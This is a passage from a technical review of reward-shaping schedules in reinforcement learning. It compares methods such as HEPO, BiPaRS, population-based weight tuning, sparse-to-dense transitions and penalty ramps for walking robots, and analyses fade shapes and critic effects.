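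EIPO worked less reliably with a second type of bonus. In the racing game Enduro, the bonus conflicted sharply with the score, and the agent did poorly because the method could not turn the bonus off completely. The published settings may explain this. Taken literally, they allow α to change by at most 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025 per update. Updates can happen at most every second iteration, so α can change by at most 0.375 over a run of 3,000 iterations. Starting from 0.5, α could not rise above 0.875, and the bonus would keep at least 53% of its weight relative to the true reward.

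Chen and colleagues suggested that EIPO might also work for hand-made shaping rewards. Lee and colleagues tested this on three robot tasks by giving HEPO a reference policy trained on the true reward alone. HEPO performed worse with this reference, and sometimes worse than training on the dense reward alone. A policy trained only on a sparse reward may learn almost nothing, in which case matching it is a very weak requirement.

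### Learning the weights directly

HEPO and EIPO adjust a single number, while other methods learn a set of weights and judge those weights by the true return of an agent trained with them. Bahrpeyma lists these two-level methods as a separate family.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, gave every state and action its own weight. In their method, BiPaRS, the agent receives

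r + z(s, a) · f(s, a)

where f is the shaping reward and z is a weight produced by a second neural network. On the lower level, the policy learns to maximise this combined reward. On the upper level, the weight network learns to maximise the true reward that the policy goes on to earn. The difficulty is to find out how a small change in the weights would change the policy. Hu and colleagues tried three approximations. One feeds the weights into the policy as an extra input, so that the effect can be calculated directly. Another traces how the weights affected the policy's latest update. The last does the same for all earlier updates as well.

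The first test of BiPaRS used a version of cart-pole where the agent loses 1 when the pole falls and otherwise receives nothing. The shaping reward was 0.1 for pushing in the direction that rights the pole. Two versions of BiPaRS raised the average weight on this reward from 1.0, one to 1.5 and the other to 1.8. The best use of a helpful shaping reward here was to strengthen it, whereas a fade would weaken it.

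The researchers then reversed the shaping reward, so the agent lost 0.1 for each correct push. An agent that received this reward at full weight did badly throughout. The BiPaRS agents learned negative weights, which turned the penalty back into a reward. Episodes last at most 200 steps. In the version of the task with continuous forces, two of the three BiPaRS methods kept the pole up for about 180 steps, close to what PPO had reached without shaping, and the third kept it up for 130. When the agents restarted training with the weights they had already learned, they learned faster and ended up performing better than PPO without shaping.

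A single learned weight for all states did even better than the full network in both of these tests, because the shaping reward was either right everywhere or wrong everywhere. The network did better only when Hu and colleagues reversed the shaping reward for half of the states, those where the pole leaned left. They also tested BiPaRS on five simulated robots with a shaping reward that discouraged strong motor commands. On the hopping robot, two versions first reduced the force of the commands, then increased it again and did far better than the baselines. In all these tests, PPO receives a usable true reward, so they do not show what happens when success is very rare.

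Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Training Wheels*, use a second learning agent to set the weights. The main agent, the student, receives its true reward plus several shaping terms, each with a weight between 0 and 1. The second agent, the teacher, observes the recent history of weights and rewards, chooses the next weights, and receives the student's true reward as its own. They tested the method on a robot driving through narrow spaces and on an off-road vehicle crossing steep, rough ground. The table gives success rates.

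| Weights of the shaping terms | Narrow spaces | Off-road, simulated | Off-road, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, set by an expert | 80.3% | 34.4% | 2 of 5 |
| Changed at random | 76.2% | 12.2% | 1 of 5 |
| Set by the teacher | 82.7% | 76.7% | 5 of 5 |

The gain in narrow spaces is about the size of the variation between runs, while the gain in simulated off-road driving is large. The physical trials are too few to add much evidence. If the teacher's policy and the expert's were equally good, the seven successes in ten trials would be split this unevenly in the teacher's favour about 8% of the time.

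In off-road driving, the teacher changed the weights of the shaped rewards as the vehicle learned but did not remove any of them. The weight for progress fell from 0.45 to 0.32, the weight of the penalty for tilting rose from 0.47 to 0.55 and then fell to 0.42, and the weight for speed rose from 0.52 to 0.65. This differs from the child's training wheels to which Wang and colleagues compare the method, which a parent eventually removes. Neither baseline used a plain fade, so we don't know whether one would have done as well.

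Some adaptive weights should never go to zero because their penalties, like the stalling penalty for ANYmal, describe something the designer wants from the finished robot. For example, *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) describes ROGER, a method that recalculates a simulated four-legged robot's penalty weights at every iteration from measured violations of limits such as body tilt. Without penalties, the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees and had an estimated 85% chance of violating the tilt limit. Of the adaptive methods compared, only ROGER and one earlier method stayed within the limits throughout training.

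### Evolving the weights: simulated football

Judging shaping weights by the final result is older than these methods. In an early large-scale example, Jaderberg and colleagues applied population-based training to a capture-the-flag video game in 2018. Population-based training runs many agents side by side, each with its own settings. From time to time, a weak agent copies the network and settings of a stronger one, and the software then changes the settings slightly at random.

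*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) used this method for simulated football between teams of two. Each of 32 agents had its own weights for scoring and conceding, and for two dense rewards, running towards the ball and moving it towards the opponents' goal. Match results alone determined which agents were copied. An agent became a candidate for replacement when its expected win rate against another agent fell below 47%.

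The dense rewards helped the players start winning early. The population's weight on running to the ball then dropped quickly, without a preset schedule, and the players gradually stopped chasing the ball and spread out over the pitch. The penalty for conceding a goal fell towards zero while the players learned to score, but rose again near the end as they learned to defend.

Two years later, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, moved to humanoid players with 56 controllable joints. They again let a population tune the weights of the shaping rewards against match results, but the players first learned to move from recordings of people and then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting. During match training, an extra term kept the players' behaviour close to these drills. The players did worse when Liu and colleagues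 added more shaping rewards, because the larger set of weights was hard to tune with a population of 16 agents. This kind of search therefore becomes harder as the designer adds terms. It also multiplies the computation needed for training by the size of the population, whereas HEPO adds only a second policy.

### The dense reward never leaves

Unlike a fade, HEPO does not end on the true reward. Once π does better at the task than π_H, α falls towards 0 and the dense reward returns to full weight, which is the opposite of what a fade does. A successful HEPO run may therefore end on the unweighted sum r + h, with whatever distortion h contains.

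Lee and colleagues accept this and argue that improvement matters more than invariance. Designers normally use a dense reward because training on the true reward alone gives poor results. Methods should therefore be compared by the policies that training can actually produce, and the theoretical optimum has little bearing on that comparison. They acknowledge that HEPO is not guaranteed to converge to the best policy. Subject to the doubts about how they used it, their benchmark supports the argument, since both invariant methods performed worse there than the ordinary dense reward.

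But the constraint only stops π from doing worse at the task than π_H, and if the dense reward has an exploit, π_H will probably find it. For example, in the sumo contest of Bansal and colleagues, π_H might learn to stand still until the match ends in a draw, and π might do the same. The two policies would have equal true returns, so the constraint would hold and α would stay at 0. The reward would then be the sum of the dense and outcome rewards, the same reward that Bansal and colleagues gave the control group that never learned to fight.

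HEPO helps when the dense reward is roughly right and π_H makes progress at the task, which gives HEPO something to improve on. The benchmark rewards meet these conditions because engineers had already removed the worst faults. For such tasks, a designer could finish a HEPO run with a period of training on the true reward alone. Lee and colleagues did not test this, and HuRL was the only method in their comparison that fades anything out.

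One recent rule does reach zero. *PGPO* (2026), a method for training language-model agents on tasks with many steps, sets the weight of its guidance for each task at

w = β (1 − p)^k

where p is the share of attempts that succeeded, β is the largest weight and k controls how quickly the weight falls. With k at 2, a task that the agent completes half the time gets a quarter of the full guidance, and a task that it always completes gets none. The rule assumes, however, that an agent fails because it needs more guidance. If it fails because it is exploiting the guidance, p stays at 0 and the weight stays at its maximum.

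### The cost of a second policy

HEPO needs no more simulated experience than PPO because its two policies split the episodes between them, but it needs roughly twice the network updates and memory. Lee and colleagues name this as an obstacle for large language models, where a second copy of the network takes a lot of computation and memory. For a small policy that controls a simulated robot, the extra computation and memory hardly matter.

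The balance is different on a physical robot, where robot time is the scarce resource. Half of it would go to a policy that the designer will throw away, and that policy's data help π only as long as the two behave alike. Lee and colleagues have some evidence for this limit. When they let one policy at a time collect the data, as EIPO does, performance dropped in the middle of training and did not catch up. They think this happened because a batch from one policy differs too much from what the other would do.

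### Measuring success when it is rare

Every method in this section needs a measurement of the true return, and a sparse reward makes that measurement poor at the time when the agent most needs guidance. Suppose, for illustration, that π succeeds in 1% of attempts and π_H in 3%. After 100 attempts each, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 100] ≈ 0.02

which is as large as the difference itself. Putting the gap two standard errors from zero takes about 390 attempts per policy. A simulator that runs thousands of robots at once does that in one batch. A physical arm that needs a minute per attempt would take 13 hours. HEPO uses its critics to get more out of each attempt, but a critic that has rarely encountered a success is unreliable too.

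Before the agent's first success, measured task performance is zero. Under HEPO and EIPO, both policies then have the same true return, so α does not change. The teacher in *Reward Training Wheels* receives no reward whichever weights it chooses, so it cannot learn. The starting weight therefore decides the outcome, and if it is above the crossover weight, the agent may settle into an exploit that no measurement will detect. A fixed fade ignores results, so it passes the crossover weight anyway. This may happen before the agent can perform the task, which leaves the agent without guidance, but the fade does not depend on a success that the dense reward is preventing.

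## The case for the opposite order: sparse first, dense later

HEPO restores the dense reward to full weight once the policy is doing well. Some researchers go further and leave out the dense reward until later in training. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, take the idea from toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue particular goals. They worry that a dense reward sends the agent straight towards the goal before it has learned much about its surroundings.

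Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the work in *From Sparse to Dense*, using mazes modelled on Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. In those experiments, rats that had first explored a maze without food did better once food appeared than rats that had found food there from the start.

### The experiment

The agent begins with the sparse reward alone. At a fixed point in training, the software adds a potential-based reward at full weight and keeps it to the end. The potential is

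Φ(s) = D − d(s)

where d is the agent's distance from the goal and D is the largest distance possible in the task. In theory this form leaves the best policy unchanged, so the agent can end training on it safely.

Park and colleagues compared this order with the sparse reward alone, the dense reward from the start, and a switch from dense to sparse. They tested each kind of switch at three times, the latest between 12% and 40% of the way through training, depending on the task. The table gives average scores over at least six runs. In the first two tasks, a simulated six-jointed arm or the tip of a pole on a cart has to reach a target that moves to a random place each episode.

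| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Sparse, then dense (early, middle, late switch) | Dense, then sparse (early, middle, late switch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.0 | 64.2 | 65.5, 65.7, 94.2 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Cart and pole | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.2, 14.6, 5.3 | 1.6, 0.4, 1.0 |
| Lunar lander | 142.5 | 139.7 | 138.7, 63.4, 168.9 | 140.8, 130.6, 142.4 |
| Cross-shaped maze, one of three goals | 57.8 | 69.5 | 69.7, 77.2, 75.4 | 55.7, 57.3, 52.0 |
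| Playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 23.0, 21.9, 25.8 | 16.1, 17.2, 17.6 |

Switching from sparse to dense gives the best score in every row. If the published spreads are standard deviations, its 30-point lead over the dense reward on the arm is about five standard errors, and its leads on the cart and the lander are between two and three. But the sparse-to-dense order was tried with three switch times on each task, which gave it three chances at a high score, while the dense reward had one. Averaged over the three switch times, the sparse-to-dense order scored 75 on the arm, 7.7 on the cart and 124 on the lander, compared with 64, 3.9 and 140 for the dense reward from the start.

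The best time to switch from sparse to dense rewards is also hard to predict. Park and colleagues place it near the first quarter of training and think that harder tasks need longer exploration. But the lander, which they call the simpler task, did best with a switch 40% of the way through training, while the arm did best at 12% (3,000 of 25,000 episodes), the latest switch they tried for it. In an extra test, an agent searched a room for one of four objects. Its success rate was 57% when the first switch came after 1 million updates, 78% after 2 million and zero after 3 million. They list the lack of an automatic way to choose the switch time as a limitation.

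### How sparse the tasks were

The lander could easily earn its "sparse" reward, which is the simulator's standard one and already rewards descending to the pad, landing gently and touching down with each leg. That explains why training on it alone did as well as adding the dense reward. In the mazes, an episode could last 20,000 steps, long enough to find the goal by wandering, and the sparse reward alone produced reasonable scores.

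Training on the sparse reward alone still scored zero after 25,000 episodes, so the first 3,000 sparse episodes almost certainly didn't teach the arm to reach its target. They may instead have amounted to exploration without a task reward, filling the replay buffer with varied movements. Soft actor-critic, the learning method here, adds a bonus for varied actions. The arm also lost a little reward at every step, so without any successes, the critic lowers its estimates for familiar states, which can leave unfamiliar ones with higher estimates.

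In the room searches, Park and colleagues tried three sizes of bonus for random actions before the switch, and the largest worked best, which also fits this reading. They did not try the obvious controls of giving the dense-only agent the same early push to explore or filling its buffer with random movements before training. Either might produce the same gain without a change of reward.

The replay buffer also complicates the comparison, because the published algorithm stores each step with the reward in force when the agent took it. At up to 500 steps per episode, the arm's first 3,000 episodes can produce 1.5 million steps stored with unshaped rewards. Unless the buffer is small, the agent learns from both old and new rewards for a while after the switch, which makes the change partly gradual.

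### Order or potential-based form

The agents that received the dense reward from the start had the same potential-based reward as the sparse-to-dense agents, so its form cannot explain why the sparse-to-dense agents did better. But it may explain much of why the dense-to-sparse agents did poorly, because removing a potential-based reward takes away the agent's guidance and in principle has no benefit.

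The guidance also ended early, after 4%, 8% or 12% of the arm's training. Most of the switched agents had probably not yet learned to reach the target by then, and even the agents that kept the guidance throughout reached only 64. Rudin and colleagues, by contrast, dropped ANYmal's direction bonus only when the robot had reached half of its maximum task reward.

The critic makes an early switch from dense to sparse worse, because removing the shaping leaves its estimates too low near the goal. For example, if D is 2 metres and the arm has never succeeded, the critic's estimate is about −1.9 at 10 cm from the target and −1.0 at 1 metre. These estimates favour staying away from the target until new experience corrects them. Switching from sparse to dense avoids this problem, because an agent without successes has roughly equal estimates everywhere, and the new reward then makes movement towards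 the target look good.

So the zeros in the arm's last column are good evidence against abruptly removing a harmless guiding reward from an agent that still needs it. They provide little evidence about fading a reward out gradually, or about removing a harmful reward from an agent that can already do the task.

Ending on a dense reward is also only as safe as the reward itself, as Bansal and colleagues found with their sumo control group.

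One test did use dense rewards without the potential-based form. A simulated warehouse robot had to deliver requested shelves and return them. The first stage rewarded deliveries, the second added a reward for returning the shelf, and the third added one for picking it up. In the largest warehouse, agents that received all three rewards from the start failed completely, while agents that received only the delivery reward for the first 3 million of 7 million steps did best. In the smallest warehouse, agents that switched stages after 1 million steps stopped delivering shelves. The results varied widely across five runs, but they suggest a poor dense reward does less harm to an agent that is already somewhat competent.

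### The claim about a smoother landscape

Park and colleagues explain their results through the policy's loss, the quantity that training reduces by adjusting the network's parameters. The loss can be pictured as a landscape, with a height for every setting of the parameters. In a wide, flat valley, small changes to the parameters raise the loss only a little, and some research on neural networks links flat valleys to better performance in new situations. Park and colleagues claim that adding the dense reward later smooths the landscape and leads the policy to a flatter valley.

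They measured sharpness as the largest rise in the loss when the parameters move by a distance of at most 0.02:

max L(θ + ε) − L(θ), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ 0.02

On the lander, the best sparse-to-dense agents had a sharpness of 7.5 and the dense-only agents 8.7, a difference smaller than either group's spread (3.4 and 4.4). Sparse-to-dense agents trained with the other two switch times had sharpness values of 27 and 1,232. On the arm, the sparse-only agents that never reached the target had the flattest valley, with a sharpness of 0.09. Park and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a useful signal to learn from. The explanation is reasonable, but it means flatness alone doesn't identify a good policy.

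A second measure, the depth of small dips in the loss, gives partial support. For the lander and the cart, the dips were shallower in the sparse-to-dense agents than in the dense-only ones at all five checkpoints after the switch. For the arm, where the gain was largest, they were deeper at the first four checkpoints and shallower only at the fifth. None of these measurements shows that a flatter valley caused the better score, because a good policy may end up with a different loss from a bad one.

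### Penalties that grow during training

Engineers who train walking robots also add dense terms later, for a different reason. These terms penalize wasted energy and jerky joint movements. An untrained robot moves so badly that, if the penalties applied from the start, they would outweigh the reward from nearly every attempt to walk. The robot could avoid them by standing still.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, solved this for the four-legged ANYmal by multiplying every cost, except those for the objective itself, by a factor that rose towards 1 during training. The robot first learned to walk and then to walk well. On the physical robot, the policy followed speed commands more accurately than the best earlier controller and used less torque. The robot also reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% above ANYmal's previous record.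 These results don't isolate the effect of the rising costs, because the method also included a learned model of the motors.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used the same strategy to train Unitree's A1, a smaller four-legged robot, and gave the numbers. The reward was

r = r_move − k(t) · c

where r_move covers forward speed, sideways movement and turning, and c is the sum of eight penalties for things like work, hard impacts, sudden changes in torque and slipping feet. The multiplier started at 0.03 and followed the rule

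k(t+1) = k(t)^0.997

which gives k(t) = 0.03^(0.997^t). It rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off:

| Training iteration | Multiplier on the penalties |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 | 0.99 |

Training lasted 15,000 iterations, so the penalties were at nearly full strength for the last 87% of training. Kumar and colleagues report that without the small multiplier, the robot learned to stay in place or to fall. Falling makes sense if it ends the episode, because a robot that loses reward at every step loses less in a shorter episode.

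An example with invented numbers shows why the ramp works. Suppose a clumsy attempt at walking earns 2 for movement and incurs penalties of 10. It beats standing still only while k is below 0.2, which this ramp reaches at about iteration 260. A practised gait that earns 6 and incurs penalties of 3 beats standing still even at k = 1. The robot has about 260 iterations to improve its gait enough that walking remains worthwhile as the penalties rise. If k rises too fast, standing still becomes the best choice again.

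Later work often ties the ramp to performance instead of a clock. In *Hold My Beer* (2025), a humanoid learns to walk gently while keeping its hands steady. The software multiplies every negative reward by a factor s that starts at 0.5 and follows the rule

s ← 0.9999 · s when episodes last under 0.4 seconds

s ← 1.0001 · s when episodes last over 2.1 seconds, up to a maximum of 1

Raising the penalty multiplier from 0.5 to 1 takes at least 6,900 upward adjustments, and the penalties shrink again if the robot starts falling early. As written, the rule covers every negative term, so it also initially halves the penalty of 500 for ending an episode early, although staying upright matters from the beginning.

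*GeCCo* (2025), which trains a four-legged robot to place its feet at chosen points and to manipulate objects, links the penalties to the difficulty of the training course. Their scale is 0 at first and rises with the level:

k = 0.25 × level

The level goes up when the robot completes at least 10 stages in an episode and down when it completes fewer than 5. After a certain level, a further penalty discourages moving a foot faster than 1.75 metres per second when walking, or 0.5 when manipulating.

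### Terms that help and terms that belong to the goal

These ramps are sometimes cited alongside sparse-to-dense training, but they start with a dense reward. The A1 earned reward for forward speed at every step from the first iteration. The ramps add requirements to the task, whereas Park and colleagues add hints about how to do it.

A designer can tell a hint from a requirement by asking whether a finished robot that did badly on the reward term would still be acceptable. Reaching is a hint, because an arm that lifts the cube is acceptable even if it never scored well for reaching. A walking robot that breaks its motors by shaking is unacceptable however well it follows commands, so a term that discourages shaking is a requirement. *SignBot* (2025), on a humanoid that uses sign language, divides its rewards along similar lines into three groups, all of which describe what the finished robot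 should do. Task rewards measure whether the robot makes the right movements, penalties discourage falls and breaches of the motors' limits, and regularization rewards cover motion style and safe operation.

Requirements on how a task is done can be harder to specify than the task itself. Hwangbo and colleagues found that teaching the ANYmal robot to stand up after a fall was as simple as their other tasks. Making it do so safely took several revisions of the penalties, because hard impacts and fast leg swings were not intuitive to express as numbers.

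With both kinds of term in one reward, the schedule becomes

r = r_success + β(t) · r_help − k(t) · c_conduct

where β falls to 0 and k rises to 1. Training then ends on r_success − c_conduct, which is the true reward for a designer who wants the task done and done well. The same physical quantity can appear on either side:

| Term | Robot | Role | Weight during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for standing | Sumo humanoid | Helps it start learning to fight | Falls to zero |
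| Bonus for heading towards the target | ANYmal | Helps it find the target | Drops to zero |
| Penalty for work by the motors | A1 | Part of walking well | Rises to full strength |
| Extra penalty for positive work by the motors | Unitree G1 | Helps it find an efficient gait | Falls to zero |

The last row comes from Choi and colleagues, who used both kinds of term at once. Their extra penalty counted only the energy the motors put into the movement, because a humanoid also has to absorb energy to stay stable. They removed this penalty along with the tilted gravity, but kept the ordinary effort penalties in the base reward. So you can't tell from a term's formula whether it should fade.

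A fixed ramp suits requirements that set a limit less well than those that set a quantity to minimise. ROGER, the method in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, adjusts the weights on speed and body tilt within each episode as the robot approaches its limit. Its simulated robot ended training at about 0.6 metres per second, compared with about 0.3 under a fixed penalty strong enough to keep it within the limit throughout.

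### What remains in dispute

Much of the disagreement about order is about terminology. An engineer who adds torque penalties late in training and a contest designer who removes a standing bonus late both end on the true reward. Park and colleagues disagree more substantially with those who fade out shaped rewards, because the true reward in their work is a bare success signal, yet their agents finish training on a reward that includes hints.

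The case for starting with sparse rewards and adding dense ones later depends partly on the dense rewards being harmless at the end of training. This is true of exact potential-based shaping but not of the sums of dense terms that most designers use.

Their other argument for starting with the sparse reward is that early hints narrow what the agent explores. In the playroom maze, agents trained on the dense reward took more direct and angular routes than agents that started on the sparse one. Fading out the dense reward at the end does not fix this, because the agent has finished exploring by then. But this is not a reason to keep the hints permanently. A designer could let the agent explore first, add the dense reward once exploration has slowed, and remove it when the agent succeeds reliably. A direct test on the arm would compare that schedule with one that keeps the hints to the end,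 with the same exploration phase in both.

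## How the timing and shape of a fade are chosen

If a schedule lets the agent explore, then adds shaping rewards and later removes them, the reward changes twice. For each change, the designer has to choose when it starts, how long it takes and what curve it follows. Most designers choose by convention or by trial and error, because few experiments compare the options. The most detailed comparison in robotics covers reward terms that designers add during training, so it only partly applies to fading them out.

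### Four shapes

The simplest shape is a step, which keeps the dense reward at full weight until a chosen iteration and then drops it to zero. This is the hard switch under another name. A linear fade over N iterations gives the dense reward the weight

β(n) = 1 − n/N

at iteration n. A cosine fade starts slowly, speeds up in the middle and slows down again at the end:

β(n) = ½ [1 + cos(πn/N)]

An exponential fade cuts the shaped reward's weight by the same percentage at every iteration. The weight never reaches zero, so the designer has to add a cut-off for training to end on the true reward alone.

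Linear fades are the most common. Bansal and colleagues used one in their simulated contests, as did Huang and colleagues in *CompetEvo* and Zhang and colleagues in *AtomicRL*. *PhysEDA* (2026), on machine learning for chip design, gives two reasons to prefer a cosine: it stays nearly flat for the first quarter of training, when the agent most needs the hints, and it avoids the abrupt end of a linear fade. "Nearly flat" slightly overstates the first advantage, since the cosine weight has fallen to 0.85 by the end of that quarter, compared with 0.75 for a linear fade. In a shorter fine-tuning run of 100 epochs, where the hints nudged the policy's choices directly, the cosine had no advantage over a small constant weight.

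### Why the weight alone says little

The designer can't tell from the weight on the chart which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, and an agent that exploits the dense term collects 1 from it at each step of a 1,000-step episode. The fade is additive, with weight β on the dense term, and there is no discounting. If an agent that does the task earns only the 1 for success, the exploit earns 1,000β, so the crossover weight, at which both earn the same, is 0.001.

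The table gives the value of the exploit during linear and cosine fades over 500 iterations, and during an exponential fade that cuts the weight by 1% per iteration. Doing the task is always worth 1.

| Iteration | Linear | Cosine | 1% cut per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 250 | 500 | 500 | 81 |
| 450 | 100 | 24 | 11 |
| 490 | 20 | 0.99 | 7.3 |
| 499 | 2 | 0.01 | 6.6 |
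| 500 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 |
| 688 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

Under the linear fade, the exploit remains the best policy until the last iteration, so the agent's incentives change abruptly at iteration 500 even though the weight falls gradually. The exponential fade has only 8% of the weight left at iteration 250, but it needs another 438 iterations to reach the crossover weight. The cosine fade reaches that weight ten iterations before the linear fade.

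A smaller exploit changes the order, so no shape is the quickest in general. If the exploit could earn only 10 dense reward per episode, the crossover weight would be 0.1. The exponential fade would reach that weight at iteration 230, the cosine fade at 398 and the linear fade at 450.

When the agent earns some dense reward while doing the task, the crossover weight is

β* = R / (D_exploit − D_task)

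where R is the true reward for success and the two D terms are the total dense rewards of the exploit and of the task done properly. A designer can estimate all three from the reward formulas before training. If β* is above 1, the exploit never pays, even at full weight. For example, in MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube*, a robot arm earns at most 1.5 for having its gripper at the cube and 30 for lifting it. Hovering beside the cube therefore earns far less than lifting it, and the reaching term can stay.

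### How practitioners pick a schedule

Most schedules fade the shaped reward according to the number of training steps or iterations completed. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, used fades that lasted 500 or 1,000 iterations. Other schedules depend on the agent's performance. Rudin and colleagues dropped a direction bonus once ANYmal earned half of the maximum task reward, while HEPO adjusts the weight throughout training based on the measured return.

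Current robot simulators tend to time a fade by how long training has run. *Curriculum Utilities*, a user guide for the Isaac Lab simulator, covers three tools for changing the training conditions, only one of which is specific to rewards. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.curriculums* shows that this tool replaces a reward term's weight with a new one in a single step, once a counter passes a number set by the designer. For any other shape, the designer has to write a function and pass it to one of the two general tools.

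mjlab's *Curriculum*, the documentation of another simulator library, describes a similar tool that changes a weight at one or more step thresholds. It suggests using the tool to bring in penalties once a robot can walk. mjlab does adjust the terrain to performance: a robot that covers enough distance moves to harder ground, and one that falls short moves to easier ground. Its built-in reward schedule has no such link, although a designer can write a function that reads a performance measure and sets the weight accordingly.

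A custom fade can easily run at the wrong speed. mjlab runs its curriculum functions whenever a simulated robot resets, and with thousands of robots in parallel, at least one resets at almost every step. Suppose a designer wants to cut a weight by 1% per iteration and writes a function that multiplies the weight by 0.99 each time it runs. With 24 steps per iteration, a typical figure for walking robots, the weight would fall to 0.1% of its starting value after about 29 iterations instead of 688. Calculating the weight from the step counter avoids this error.

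RSL-RL, a training library from leggedrobotics, comes closer to offering a ready-made fade. It has constant, step and linear schedules, and for a linear schedule the designer sets when the change begins, when it ends and the final weight. But these schedules apply to an exploration bonus, not to hand-made shaping terms.

In MotrixLab's lifting task, too, only the penalty weights are scheduled, and they change at step 10,000. Ready-made schedules are mostly for adding requirements late in training, so a designer who wants to fade out a hint usually has to build the fade.

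### The critic at the changeover

Smooth fades are popular partly because an abrupt change of reward leaves the critic with the wrong estimates. For example, suppose that the dense reward pays 0.5 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. The critic learns to predict a return of

0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

The designer then switches to a sparse reward of 1, given when the agent completes the task and the episode ends. For an agent that will succeed in 200 steps, the correct estimate is now 0.99^200, or about 0.13, so the critic's estimate is more than 370 times too high.

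While the critic still predicts a value of 50, an ordinary step with no reward gives an error of 0 + 0.99 × 50 − 50 = −0.5, so every action looks slightly worse than predicted. The step that completes the task has no next state, so its error is 1 + 0 − 50 = −49. The agent's rare success therefore gets a far more negative error than an ordinary step, and an actor-critic method makes the action that led to it less probable.

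The critic's estimate corrects slowly if the critic learns from one step at a time. Even if the critic fully matched its new target in each round of updates, the estimate would fall by only 1% per round and take about 590 rounds to get from 50 to 0.13. PPO usually adds up rewards over many steps before using the critic's estimate, which speeds up the correction.

This loss is often temporary. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained on one goal and then on another often lost reward at the changeover but recovered quickly. Some agents lost no reward, because the new goal had a feature they had already learned to pursue.

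Designers have three main remedies. The most common is to fade gradually. In the example, a linear fade over 500 iterations lowers the critic's target by about 0.1 per iteration, instead of by 50 at once. *A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation* (2026), which models how brain cells gather evidence, applies the same idea to the size of a reward. The reward for each correct choice was 10 for the first 500 trials, then fell linearly to 1 over the next 250 so that the part of the network that estimates value could adapt smoothly.

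A gradual fade prevents the shock of a sudden change in reward, but the critic may still be unable to detect success until late in the fade. At half weight, the dense reward contributes 25 to the critic's estimate, so a 1% error is 0.25, about twice the value of a success 200 steps away.

Separate critics for the true and the dense reward, as in HEPO, avoid this problem. The software adds up their estimates, so a change in β alters only the sum:

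V = V_true + β · V_dense

Separate critics also let the designer check which reward is driving the agent's behaviour. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) split the estimates in this way for a simulated two-legged walker and found that the penalty for failure dominated early learning. It then started that penalty at 1% of its full weight and raised it to nearly full weight over about a million training updates. With this change, the reward for moving forward drove the agent's behaviour from early on.

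The third remedy is for off-policy methods, whose stored steps otherwise keep their old rewards. Suppose a buffer holds a million steps, training lasts two million, and the designer changes the reward halfway. The buffer is then full of steps with the old reward, and the last of them leave only when training ends. The software can instead store each reward term separately and add the terms up, using the current weights, whenever it draws a step from the buffer. This adds one stored number per reward term to each step.

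### A test of triggers, dates and lengths

Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, compared several of these choices. They trained simulated robots to do a task smoothly and with little effort. As with the walking robots, early penalties can teach a robot to stand still, so Freitag and colleagues trained it on the task first and added the penalties for jerky or forceful movement later. The reward is

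r = (1 − w) · r_base + w · r_aux

where r_base contains the terms that help the robot learn the task and r_aux the terms for how it should behave. The weight w is 0 in the first phase. When a trigger fires, w rises to a target value below 1 and stays there. The buffer stores r_base and r_aux separately, so the software can rescore old steps with the current w. Freitag and colleagues added this method to two off-policy algorithms, TD3 and soft actor-critic.

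They tested three triggers:

- **Actor fit.** The trigger fires when the policy's loss stays below −50 for 20 checks in a row. The loss is roughly minus the critic's estimate of the return, so the critic must expect a return above 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, that corresponds to about 0.5 per step.
- **Reward threshold.** The trigger fires when the average task reward over the last 1,000 steps reaches 0.5, where 1 is the maximum.
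- **Plateau.** The software fits a line to the recent task reward, using a method that gives outliers less influence. The trigger fires when the slope stays below 0.001 for ten checks, provided that the robot earns at least 1.5 times as much as a random policy. Without this condition, the trigger could fire before learning had begun, when the curve is also flat.

The plateau trigger is the most general because the designer doesn't need to know in advance what a good score is. An earlier version of the work, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2025), relied on actor fit alone and made a hard switch. Its threshold needed tuning. It was −50 on one set of tasks, but on a mobile robot it was −10 for TD3 and −20 for soft actor-critic.

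The main experiments in 2026 used the plateau trigger and a linear change over 200,000 steps, with three random seeds per result. The baseline received the full reward from the start.

| Tasks | Measure | Full reward from the start | Task first, then full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 control tasks (DeepMind Control Suite) | Average task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| Mobile robot that has to reach a goal among obstacles | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
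| 4 robot-arm tasks (ManiSkill3) | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |

The robot-arm result holds only for a target weight of 0.25. At higher weights the success rate fell for both methods, and at 0.75 it was close to zero. The order of training helped the robot learn despite moderate penalties, but not when the penalties outweighed the task. In the earlier version of the work, staging also made little difference on tasks that already favour small movements, such as balancing a pole, or on tasks that the agent could not learn at all.

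### When to switch and how quickly

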